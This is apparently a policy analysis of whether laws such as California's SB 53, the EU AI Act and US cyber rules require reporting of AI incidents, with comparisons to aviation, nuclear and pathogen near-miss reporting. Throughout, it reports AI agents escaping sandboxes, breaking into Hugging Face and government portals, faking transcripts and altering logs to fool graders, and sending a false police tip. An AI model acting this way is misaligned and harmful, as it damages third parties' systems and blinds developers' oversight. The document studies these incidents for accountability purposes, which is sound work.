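Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena analysed all three together because they use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Writing soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They rule out three of the four categories because each requires actual harm, which is clearly right. Nothing suggests that the agents took a frontier model's weights. The agents did escape OpenAI's control, but nobody was hurt. They also did two of the things the law lists under catastrophic harm, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer, but the damage was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

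The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, but noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports supplied that evidence. The agents had found a way to produce ExploitGym's answers without solving the tasks, and many then tried to keep the automatic scorer from detecting this. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked results of this kind, and that all of these were tests that were easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, but METR and Redwood did not see them successfully change the underlying record.

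OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to fool automatic graders and seldom tried to fool people. It could therefore argue that the agents did not deceive "the frontier developer", or that a grader is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. Neither argument is very persuasive, because OpenAI can only supervise thousands of agents through software, and it relied on the grader to learn what its models could do. The law also refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls, so even a failed attempt may be enough.

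SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI says the agents were not attempting the task as it had intended.

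The last condition is that the model deceives its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities adds to the risk, and a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI could also argue that the apparent danger came from the hacking, not from the deception, which consisted of clumsy attempts to cheat on a test.

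The August evidence makes it harder to separate the deception from the cyberattack. METR and Redwood examined the agents' written reasoning and found that their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The deception therefore helped cause the cyberattack. OpenAI also called the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape", which would make it harder for the company to deny that the incident demonstrated a greater risk. A court could still side with OpenAI, but the case for reporting is considerably stronger than it was in July.

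California's officials decided the question before this evidence came out. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then summarised the thresholds as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents only in terms of death, injury and financial damage. Neither summary mentions deception, the one category that could plausibly apply.

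The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cyber incident they are involved in. That is true, but it does not answer the question about deception. In the same article, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. It might have, but SB 1047 covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have objected that the breach did not.

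If OpenAI did have to report, it had 15 days from discovering the critical safety incident. That discovery could have come on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach, or later, when its investigators found the deception. Under SB 53, the report could have consisted of a date and a few sentences, which would have been much less informative than the technical report OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list questions officials would need to ask, including how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered both at length in its technical report.

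### The EU AI Act and the two models

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market.

This argument is convincing for the research model. OpenAI first described it as "pre-release", then said a week later that it was an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, but the company had planned to keep them inside a laboratory.

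Küsters's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, an exemption for testing before release does not obviously apply. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested had fewer safeguards than the product, but the two would probably count as one model under the Commission's guidelines.

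The breach would also have to be serious. It is doubtful whether the damage at Hugging Face met the Act's definition, which requires something like serious harm to property. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and administrator-level access to another company's infrastructure is serious in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report by 25 July. OpenAI's published accounts of the breach do not mention a report, though according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

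The table shows the earliest plausible start for each deadline, assuming that Hugging Face was reasonably certain of the intrusion on 13 July.

| Company | Duty | Clock could start | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | NIS2, if it is a cloud provider | 13 July | 14 July |
| Hugging Face | GDPR, if the breach put personal data at risk | 13 July | 16 July |
| Hugging Face | CISA's draft, if it had been in force and covered the company | 13 July | 16 July |
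| OpenAI, for its own network | NIS2, if it is a cloud provider | 5 July | 6 July |
| OpenAI, for its own network | CISA's draft, if it had been in force | 5 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI, as the source | EU code of practice, if the Act covers the test | 20 July | 25 July |
| OpenAI, as the source | SB 53, if the deception category applies | 20 July | 4 August |

### The German wiki: a report without a date

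In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

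A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Nobody has explained which legal duty, if any, the report was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable loss, so the incident may not be serious enough to require a report under the Act or the code, and OpenAI may have filed voluntarily.

The missing date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the five-day deadline had probably passed before OpenAI said anything publicly. Otherwise, there may have been no deadline. The Commission presumably knows which case applies, but nobody else can judge whether the first known report of this kind was on time.

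A law that relied on the victim to report the incident would have worked no better. A dormant website is unlikely to have anyone watching it, and even an attentive owner might have mistaken thousands of strange posts for spam.

### The Medicare portal: nobody had to tell the government

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

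Australia's critical infrastructure law requires whoever is responsible for an affected asset to report the incident. Even if the portal was a critical infrastructure asset, its operator could not report an intrusion it had not noticed, and the law did not require OpenAI to report an intrusion on somebody else's system. Under India's directions, by contrast, CERT-In expects a report from any organisation that notices an incident. OpenAI could therefore have had to report a similar breach of an Indian portal within six hours of noticing it, if the incident was severe enough and India could enforce the rule against a foreign developer.

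### Anthropic's intrusions: old logs and a smaller model

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company had checked about 141,000 test logs and found three intrusions into real organisations. An outside company that ran the tests had left them connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets, and Claude entered their systems using very basic techniques. Anthropic told the organisations and stopped its tests.

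Anthropic announced these cases on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The cases therefore do not meet the first condition of SB 53's deception category, and because nobody was hurt, none of the law's other categories applies.

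Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If its training fell below SB 53's computing threshold, California would not have required a report even if the model had seriously injured somebody. The threshold is a reasonable guide to which models could help make a weapon, but a much weaker model left connected to the internet can get into a poorly protected system.

The organisations whose systems Claude entered may have had their own reporting duties, depending on their industry and what data Claude reached. They could not report the intrusions until they knew about them, and the evidence was in Anthropic's logs.

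### A false tip that broke into nothing

In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a public website that collects information about unsolved murders, so the incident involved no intrusion. The police system marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The website worked as intended, because anyone may submit a tip. A false tip does not expose secret data or stop the site from working. It might count as a loss of integrity, since it adds false information to police records, but laws on data integrity mainly cover altering records without permission. The state AI laws do not apply either, because nobody was hurt. The voluntary American guidance on control incidents fits better, if sending the tip was a significant action and broke the limits Anthropic had set.

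The harm would have been greater if officers had believed the tip and questioned an innocent person. Anthropic told the police more than two months later, by which time they might already have acted on the tip.

### Who found out, and how late

| Incident | Harm | Who found it | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | Source's duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and test data | Hugging Face | Within days; the source on 20 July | 16 July; the source on 21 July | Arguable under SB 53 and the EU code |
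| OpenAI's research network | Administrator control, stolen secrets | OpenAI, after an outage | 5 July, nine days after agents took control | In outline on 21 July | Arguable under NIS2 |
| German wiki | No measurable loss | Outside researchers | Unknown | September, months later | Unclear, though OpenAI filed an EU report |
| Medicare portal | Minor direct effects | Apparently OpenAI | September, about three months later | Not before September | None under Australia's infrastructure law |
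| Anthropic's four intrusions | Entry to real organisations' systems | Anthropic; three from old logs | After Anthropic's review, for those three | Three on 30 July, the fourth by 9 September | No clear duty |
| False police tip | A tip marked as spam | Anthropic, in late September | Early October, more than two months later | 9 October | None |

Hugging Face, a technology company with security staff and its own AI tools for detecting intrusions, is the only outside organisation known to have caught the agents itself. The long delays affected a government health portal and a police tip line, whose operators had to wait for the developer to tell them. A legal duty on the developer to notify affected organisations would make the most difference in cases like these, but existing law is least likely to impose one when the damage is small.

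The damage was small partly because of luck. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for help with a test. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters, and they stole credentials for databases and cloud services. The same access at a hospital could have endangered patients even if the agents did not intend to harm them.

Snow told the California hearing that the state had learned about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure, not under any reporting law. Anthropic found its first three intrusions only because OpenAI had published an account of its own.

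But voluntary disclosures cannot show how common these incidents are. When KQED covered the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. Meta had disclosed one by the hearing on 10 August, so its lack of disclosure in July was not evidence that its models had had no such failures. Companies that search their logs thoroughly will also tend to find more incidents, and may look worse as a result.

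Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three intrusions, or roughly one in 47,000. That rate applies only to one company's cyber tests, where an intrusion was possible only if a mistake had connected the model to the internet. It is very weak evidence of how often intrusions occur when agents work for days on ordinary tasks with internet access.

Developers also decide which questions outsiders may investigate. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the data they received covered 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of its response. They took no payment, and their findings on deception were unflattering to OpenAI, but they could not check its account of the earlier warnings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue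 AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents.

Government investigators may be able to obtain the missing information. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports a separate inquiry by 15 Republican attorneys general. Both began after OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible. Without that disclosure, Hugging Face might still be looking for an unknown attacker.

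## What reporting systems have delivered

Reports under cyber law usually go to an agency in confidence, so outsiders can judge the reporting systems only from occasional published totals. The main exception is listed companies in the United States, which file their reports publicly.

### Cyber law: the threshold decides the count

Item 1.05, the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents, has produced few disclosures. About 25 of the several thousand companies it covers reported incidents under it in its first year. The law firm Paul Hastings also counted updates and voluntary disclosures, and still found only 75 filings from 48 companies. Most were filed within eight days of the company discovering the incident. Fewer than one in ten described a material effect on the business, even though the rule applies only to material incidents.

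Companies seem to have filed out of caution. Microsoft filed under Item 1.05 in January 2024, after Russian state hackers had read some of its executives' email, but said the incident had not materially affected its operations. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and to announce the rest under a different heading. Many then did so, so the number of Item 1.05 filings can fall even if the number of attacks does not.

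At least one company has used the national security delay. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and AT&T told investors and the public in July, weeks after investigators had learned of the theft.

Federal agencies reported 32,211 incidents in the 2023 financial year and classed 11 of them as major. The total is more than a thousand times the number of companies that used Item 1.05 in its first year. Differences in attack rates don't account for a gap that large. Agencies also have to report small incidents, and they have no share price that could fall when they do.

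In Europe, too, the number of reports differs widely between laws. From 2018 to 2022, national authorities reported between about 150 and 170 significant telecom incidents a year to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. System failures caused more than half of these, and malicious acts fewer than one in ten, because the thresholds depended mainly on how many users lost service and for how long. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day under the GDPR across Europe in the year to January 2025, or more than 130,000 in total. A theft of model weights that disrupted no telecom service and exposed no personal data would not have appeared in either count. There is not yet a comparable EU-wide count to show how the trade-secrets trigger for digital providers works in practice.

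CISA's forecast for CIRCIA falls between these extremes. It estimates about 210,000 reports over eleven years, or roughly 19,000 a year. The yearly figure would be higher once reporting began, because the eleven years include a period before the rule takes effect. The average works out to one report a year for every 17 of the roughly 316,000 covered entities. The forecast depends heavily on the draft rule's definitions. Many commenters on the draft asked for closer alignment with other federal rules, according to Mascellino.

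They had reason to complain about duplication. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more that had been proposed. The definitions, deadlines and forms differed, and the department recommended a model version of each. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found a related problem in 2020. It compared the security rules that four agencies imposed on state governments and found that between 49% and 79% of the requirements had details that conflicted with another agency's. In October 2026 Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reported that GAO's latest panel had heard the same complaint, because a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies.

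Duplicate reporting requirements can still leave gaps in coverage. A power company may have to report the same ransomware attack several times, while a private AI developer may have no duty to report a stolen model.

### How many incidents never become reports

The best measurement of under-reporting came from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang. The FBI got inside the gang's network in July 2022 and watched it for about six months, so it could compare the gang's own list of victims with the victims who had asked for help. Only about 20% had reported the attack to law enforcement, the FBI's director said in January 2023.

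Many of those victims had no legal duty to call the police, so a mandate might do better. In another respect, however, ransomware is the easiest kind of attack to count, because the criminals tell the victim what they have done. Someone who quietly copies a file does not. The number of reports, *R*, depends on the number of incidents, *N*, and on three shares:

*R = N × d × q × f*

Here *d* is the share of incidents that anyone detects, *q* the share of those that the organisation recognises as reportable, and *f* the share of those that it reports. For Hive, *d* was close to 1, so the 20% mostly reflects *q* and *f*. Suppose, for illustration, that companies detected half of all thefts of AI secrets, judged half of those reportable, and reported four in five of the thefts they judged reportable. Officials would hear about one theft in five, even though companies reported most of the thefts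 they thought the law covered.

A mandate with penalties can raise *f*, but it does little to raise *d*, and a vague threshold makes *q* depend on the judgment of the company's lawyers. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions connected with the SolarWinds compromise. One of them, Unisys, had described its cyber risks to investors as hypothetical, although it had detected the theft of gigabytes of data in two intrusions. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to the theft of a model, because the loss was silent and hard to value in dollars.

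By the same formula, a rising count is hard to interpret. If detection improves from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, the number of reports triples. A government would be wrong to treat that increase as a rise in crime, or to treat a low count as evidence of safety.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of their usefulness. In 2020, one victim, the security company FireEye, exposed the SolarWinds campaign by reporting intruders it had found in its own network. No federal cyber law required FireEye to tell the government, but its report led to the discovery of the same attackers in nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. CISA has also had some success with warnings that do not depend on reports from victims. In 2023 it sent more than 1,200 notices to organisations whose networks criminals had entered but not yet encrypted, based mostly on tips from researchers and companies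 that watch internet traffic. The hours or days between entry and encryption gave the victims a chance to remove the intruder. An AI developer that sees a customer planning break-ins has similar advance knowledge.

### The AI laws have produced no public count

Neither California's emergency services office nor the EU's AI Office appears to have published how many AI incident reports it has received. SB 53 requires the California office to publish anonymised, aggregated information each year, starting in January 2027. The state learned of the summer's incidents from the companies' own announcements, so the office's first annual report could show very few submissions, possibly none. A count of zero might mean that no critical safety incident had happened or that developers had read the definition narrowly, and readers could not tell which from aggregated information.

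The only publicly known report in Europe is the one OpenAI filed about its agents' messages on a German wiki. The Next Web points out that reports under the EU's code of practice go to the AI Office and national authorities but not to the public. There are good reasons for confidentiality, but the Commission could publish a yearly total of reports without naming anyone.

Few other governments have a reporting system that could produce figures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment could have missed confidential arrangements, but a reporting channel would be of little use if developers could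 not find out about it.

Public databases fill part of the gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor draws incidents from news coverage, and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions and encourages them with a leaderboard. These methods work reasonably well when a chatbot gives somebody bad advice in public, but they cannot detect a model's escape from a test environment unless somebody inside the company talks about it. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, although mature high-risk industries treat such reporting as a normal part of detection.

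### OpenAI's misalignment reports

The closest thing to such a system is a voluntary one from OpenAI, which published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026 with reports on six cases. Misalignment here means that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The framework covers such behaviour in training and testing as well as in products, whether or not it caused injury or financial loss.

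OpenAI had promised the framework after outside researchers exposed the wiki incident. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. This was partly because OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE, had treated misalignment largely as a research question and described it in research publications. Results filed as research may wait months for a paper, without anyone asking whether outsiders need to know sooner.

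*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's new disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, which safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. OpenAI may issue an initial notice in the meantime, but security, legal duties and the need to let others fix a flaw can delay the details. An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

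The slow track is the most important weakness, because when a case involves third parties, someone outside the company may need to act. A delay does little harm if an agent has only left misleading notes for itself, since this affects nobody else for the moment. But if an agent has used another person's password, the owner should change it that day. OpenAI can warn the owner privately before it publishes anything, but the publication targets do not measure whether it does.

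*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. All four of the newest cases happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in mid-October, about sixteen weeks after it happened. Most of the delay came before anybody at OpenAI knew there was something to report, so the six-day and 12-day targets had little to do with it.

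Companies can publish incidents quickly when they detect them quickly. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, and OpenAI published the case on its page within ten days.

The published reports contain much more than the state laws require. They describe what the model was doing, what it did wrong and how OpenAI has responded, often quoting the model's written reasoning. In one of the cases OpenAI marked "critical", a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI also disclosed that the grader had marked some of the resulting answers correct. This is useful to other developers because a model rewarded for such answers in training may learn to break in again. But OpenAI did not name the website, so readers cannot tell whether its operator knew what had happened.

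The 19 reports are a poor measure of how many events occurred. One of the first six cases covers 27 separate summaries in which a model had written itself unauthorised instructions. Another covers uploads to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI did not say how often this had happened. Forlini's October article dates the earliest case to January, perhaps because of how OpenAI labels that report. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. A company that groups many failures into one report will appear to have fewer of them.

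OpenAI's response to the incidents will also distort future counts. It has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should lower *N* by preventing some incidents. It also now monitors all traffic from both, which should raise *d* by revealing more of the incidents that remain. If the page gains 30 cases next spring, readers will not know how much of the increase reflects a change in *N* or in *d*.

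The first six cases all came from unreleased models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) noted in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. Outsiders would have had almost no chance of finding most of them. OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". The reports provide some of that evidence, but OpenAI selects the cases and extracts, and nobody outside can check what it left out. OpenAI could also stop publishing the reports. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

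Anthropic has no publicly known equivalent framework. It has published its cases in batches after internal reviews, in July, September and October, and does not appear to have set itself a deadline. Unlike most of OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's July disclosure gave the number of test runs searched as well as the number of intrusions, so a later review could show whether the rate had changed. Anthropic's threat reports also cover misuse by customers, as in case B. OpenAI's misalignment framework leaves out such misuse, which the company covers in separate publications.

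OpenAI's framework would cover case C well. It would not cover case A, because an outsider who steals weights does not make the model misbehave. Neither company has publicly promised to announce such a theft.

### Aviation, nuclear power and dangerous pathogens

Other industries have collected reports of near misses for decades, and they differ mainly in how they persuade people to make them.

| System in the United States | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Approximate volume | What the public sees |
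|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, to NASA | Ten days, to qualify for protection | 100,000 reports a year | A database without names |
| Reactor event reports | Plant operators, to the nuclear regulator | Hours for urgent events, 60 days for the full report | A few hundred a year, from 94 reactors | Most reports in full |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Laboratories, to health or agriculture officials | Immediately, with a form within seven days | 150 to 250 releases and around ten losses a year | Annual totals |

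Aviation's reporting system began after a crash in December 1974, when an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

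The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but few pilots used it because the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else reads a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless the event was a crime or an accident. The number of reports suggests that pilots know they benefit from reporting.

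A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, and courts cannot admit its conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages. This independence lets the Board criticise the regulator as well as the airline, which would be difficult for an agency investigating its own rules.

It is hard to say how much the reports have improved safety. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the joint government and industry team that worked on reducing it. The team used incident data to choose its priorities, but better aircraft and cockpit warning systems also contributed. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that helicopters and commercial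 aircraft had already come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in measuring near misses. For each notable event, their analysts estimate the probability that it would have damaged the reactor's core, given what had already failed. A probability of at least one in a million makes the event a "precursor", and at least one in a thousand makes it a "significant precursor". The estimate measures how much protection was left, so an event can score high even if it hurt nobody. A failed pump with three working spares scores low, while the same failure with no spares may score very high.

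This method also grew out of a missed warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard of the first event. The industry responded by founding its own institute, which shares lessons among plants in confidence, while the regulator's reports stay public. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Some of that decline came from better training and equipment rather than from reporting.

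Biological research offers the most direct comparison with stolen weights. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report a theft or loss as soon as they discover it, even if nobody has fallen ill or they have already recovered the material. Most of the "releases" in the annual totals are possible exposures of staff, few of which lead to infection, so the system routinely collects near misses.

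The program still depends on laboratories knowing what they have. In July 2014 a government scientist found six vials labelled as smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, apparently there since the 1950s. No inventory had listed them, so no laboratory could have reported them missing. The program also covers only listed pathogens, and nobody has a full count of accidents in other American laboratories. Security is the usual reason for publishing totals instead of details. This protects the laboratories, but it means outsiders can't learn much from any single case.

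### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation reporting systems can promise anonymity because hundreds of thousands of people could have written any report. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if one reported that an agent had escaped through a package server, most people in the field would know which company it was, even with the name removed. Companies might therefore need legal protection more than anonymity.

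Pilots also report as individuals, directly to NASA rather than through their employer. OpenAI's employees can flag a case, but senior leaders at the company make the final decision. An engineer who thinks a theft has gone unreported has no reporting channel as routine as NASA's form.

Aviation can also publicize a dangerous landing approach without making it more dangerous, whereas an account of how someone copied a model's weights could help other attackers. CISA can already protect some voluntary reports from disclosure under a program for critical infrastructure information, as Mascellino notes. Model failures are closer to the aviation case, and developers can usually publish them once they have fixed the flaw.

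Regulators in both older industries can also calculate incident rates by dividing incidents by flights or by hours of reactor operation, and a crash or a melted core is hard to miss. AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent unit. Test runs, hours of agent activity and numbers of users would each give a different rate, and none of these measures would include a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

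AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A lesson about a valve stays useful for as long as the reactor runs, often 40 years or more, while developers may replace a model within months. This somewhat limits the value of lessons about a particular model's behavior. It matters much less for lessons about the causes of the 2026 incidents, such as test environments with a way out to the internet and alerts that staff dismissed, because those problems would remain when a new model ran on the same network.

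## What AI-specific reporting should add

Legislators who want better reports about AI could name AI developers and model weights in existing cyber rules, create a separate duty to report AI incidents, or rely on voluntary and confidential cooperation between developers and governments.

### Amend cyber law, write a new duty, or cooperate

Amending cyber law would require the least new legal text. CISA could list stolen model weights among its examples of a substantial incident and apply its rule to frontier developers of any size. The European Commission could state that a company selling online access to its models is a cloud provider. Security teams already know how to report to cyber agencies, and those agencies can warn other likely targets. CIRCIA also gives the reporter some protection from liability. Britain's government has also said it will look at how its cyber Bill could deal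 with serious AI incidents.

This would solve most of the problem in case A but little of it in cases B and C, where the attacker breaks into another company. In the United States, only Congress could require reports of near misses, which CISA considers outside its statute.

A separate reporting duty can be based on what the developer knows. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it does harm. Developers also have the least institutional incentive to report it. This is the best argument for a new mandate, and it applies most strongly to case B.

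The White House has so far preferred cooperation. In early August 2026 it showed companies a framework for overseeing the most powerful models before their release. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that such models cause, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The case for cooperation is reasonable because officials can start without waiting for Congress and change their questions as models change, and companies may tell them in confidence what they would not put in a public filing.

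The framework also shows how fragile such arrangements are. The White House did not publish it, and companies at the August meeting could not photograph it, so they are largely working from memory. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making one. Nobody could show that a company had broken that rule, though a company could follow it in good faith. The administration seems to have wanted more by October, when its task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

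Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. A mandate reduces that disadvantage by requiring competitors to report too. Naming model weights in the cyber rules would still be worthwhile in the meantime, since CISA's rule is nearly finished and no AI bill in Congress is close to becoming law.

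### The proposals in Congress

The main bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two committees on 23 July. The bill uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but removes the words about death and injury from two of them. Developers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of such a model.

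A shorter bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals only with reporting. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 25 June. He argued that the government needs these reports to act quickly when something goes wrong with a highly capable system, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would give developers seven days to report, or less if there is an imminent risk of serious harm. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as events, so a developer might have to report a capability before anyone has misused it.

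Neither bill looks likely to pass soon. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Anthropic's June proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would require developers to report the theft of weights within 15 days, whether or not anybody is hurt. They would still have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, so the proposal would close the gap in case A but leave most of the gap in case C.

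In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for its licensed evaluators. Officials can learn about a dangerous model before an incident through such a rule, but because it depends on periodic assessments, they would not learn through it about a theft that happened the day after one.

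Critics objected strongly to the draft, mostly to its limits on the government's power to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but thinks its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better. Anthropic has said it will revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

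| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the Commerce Department designates, by capability or other thresholds | Those above 10²⁵ operations with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |
| Deadline | 72 hours | Seven days | 15 days |
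| Case A: stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case B: AI-enabled intrusion | No | Arguably, if the attack shows a sufficiently dangerous capability | No |
| Case C: model failure | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |

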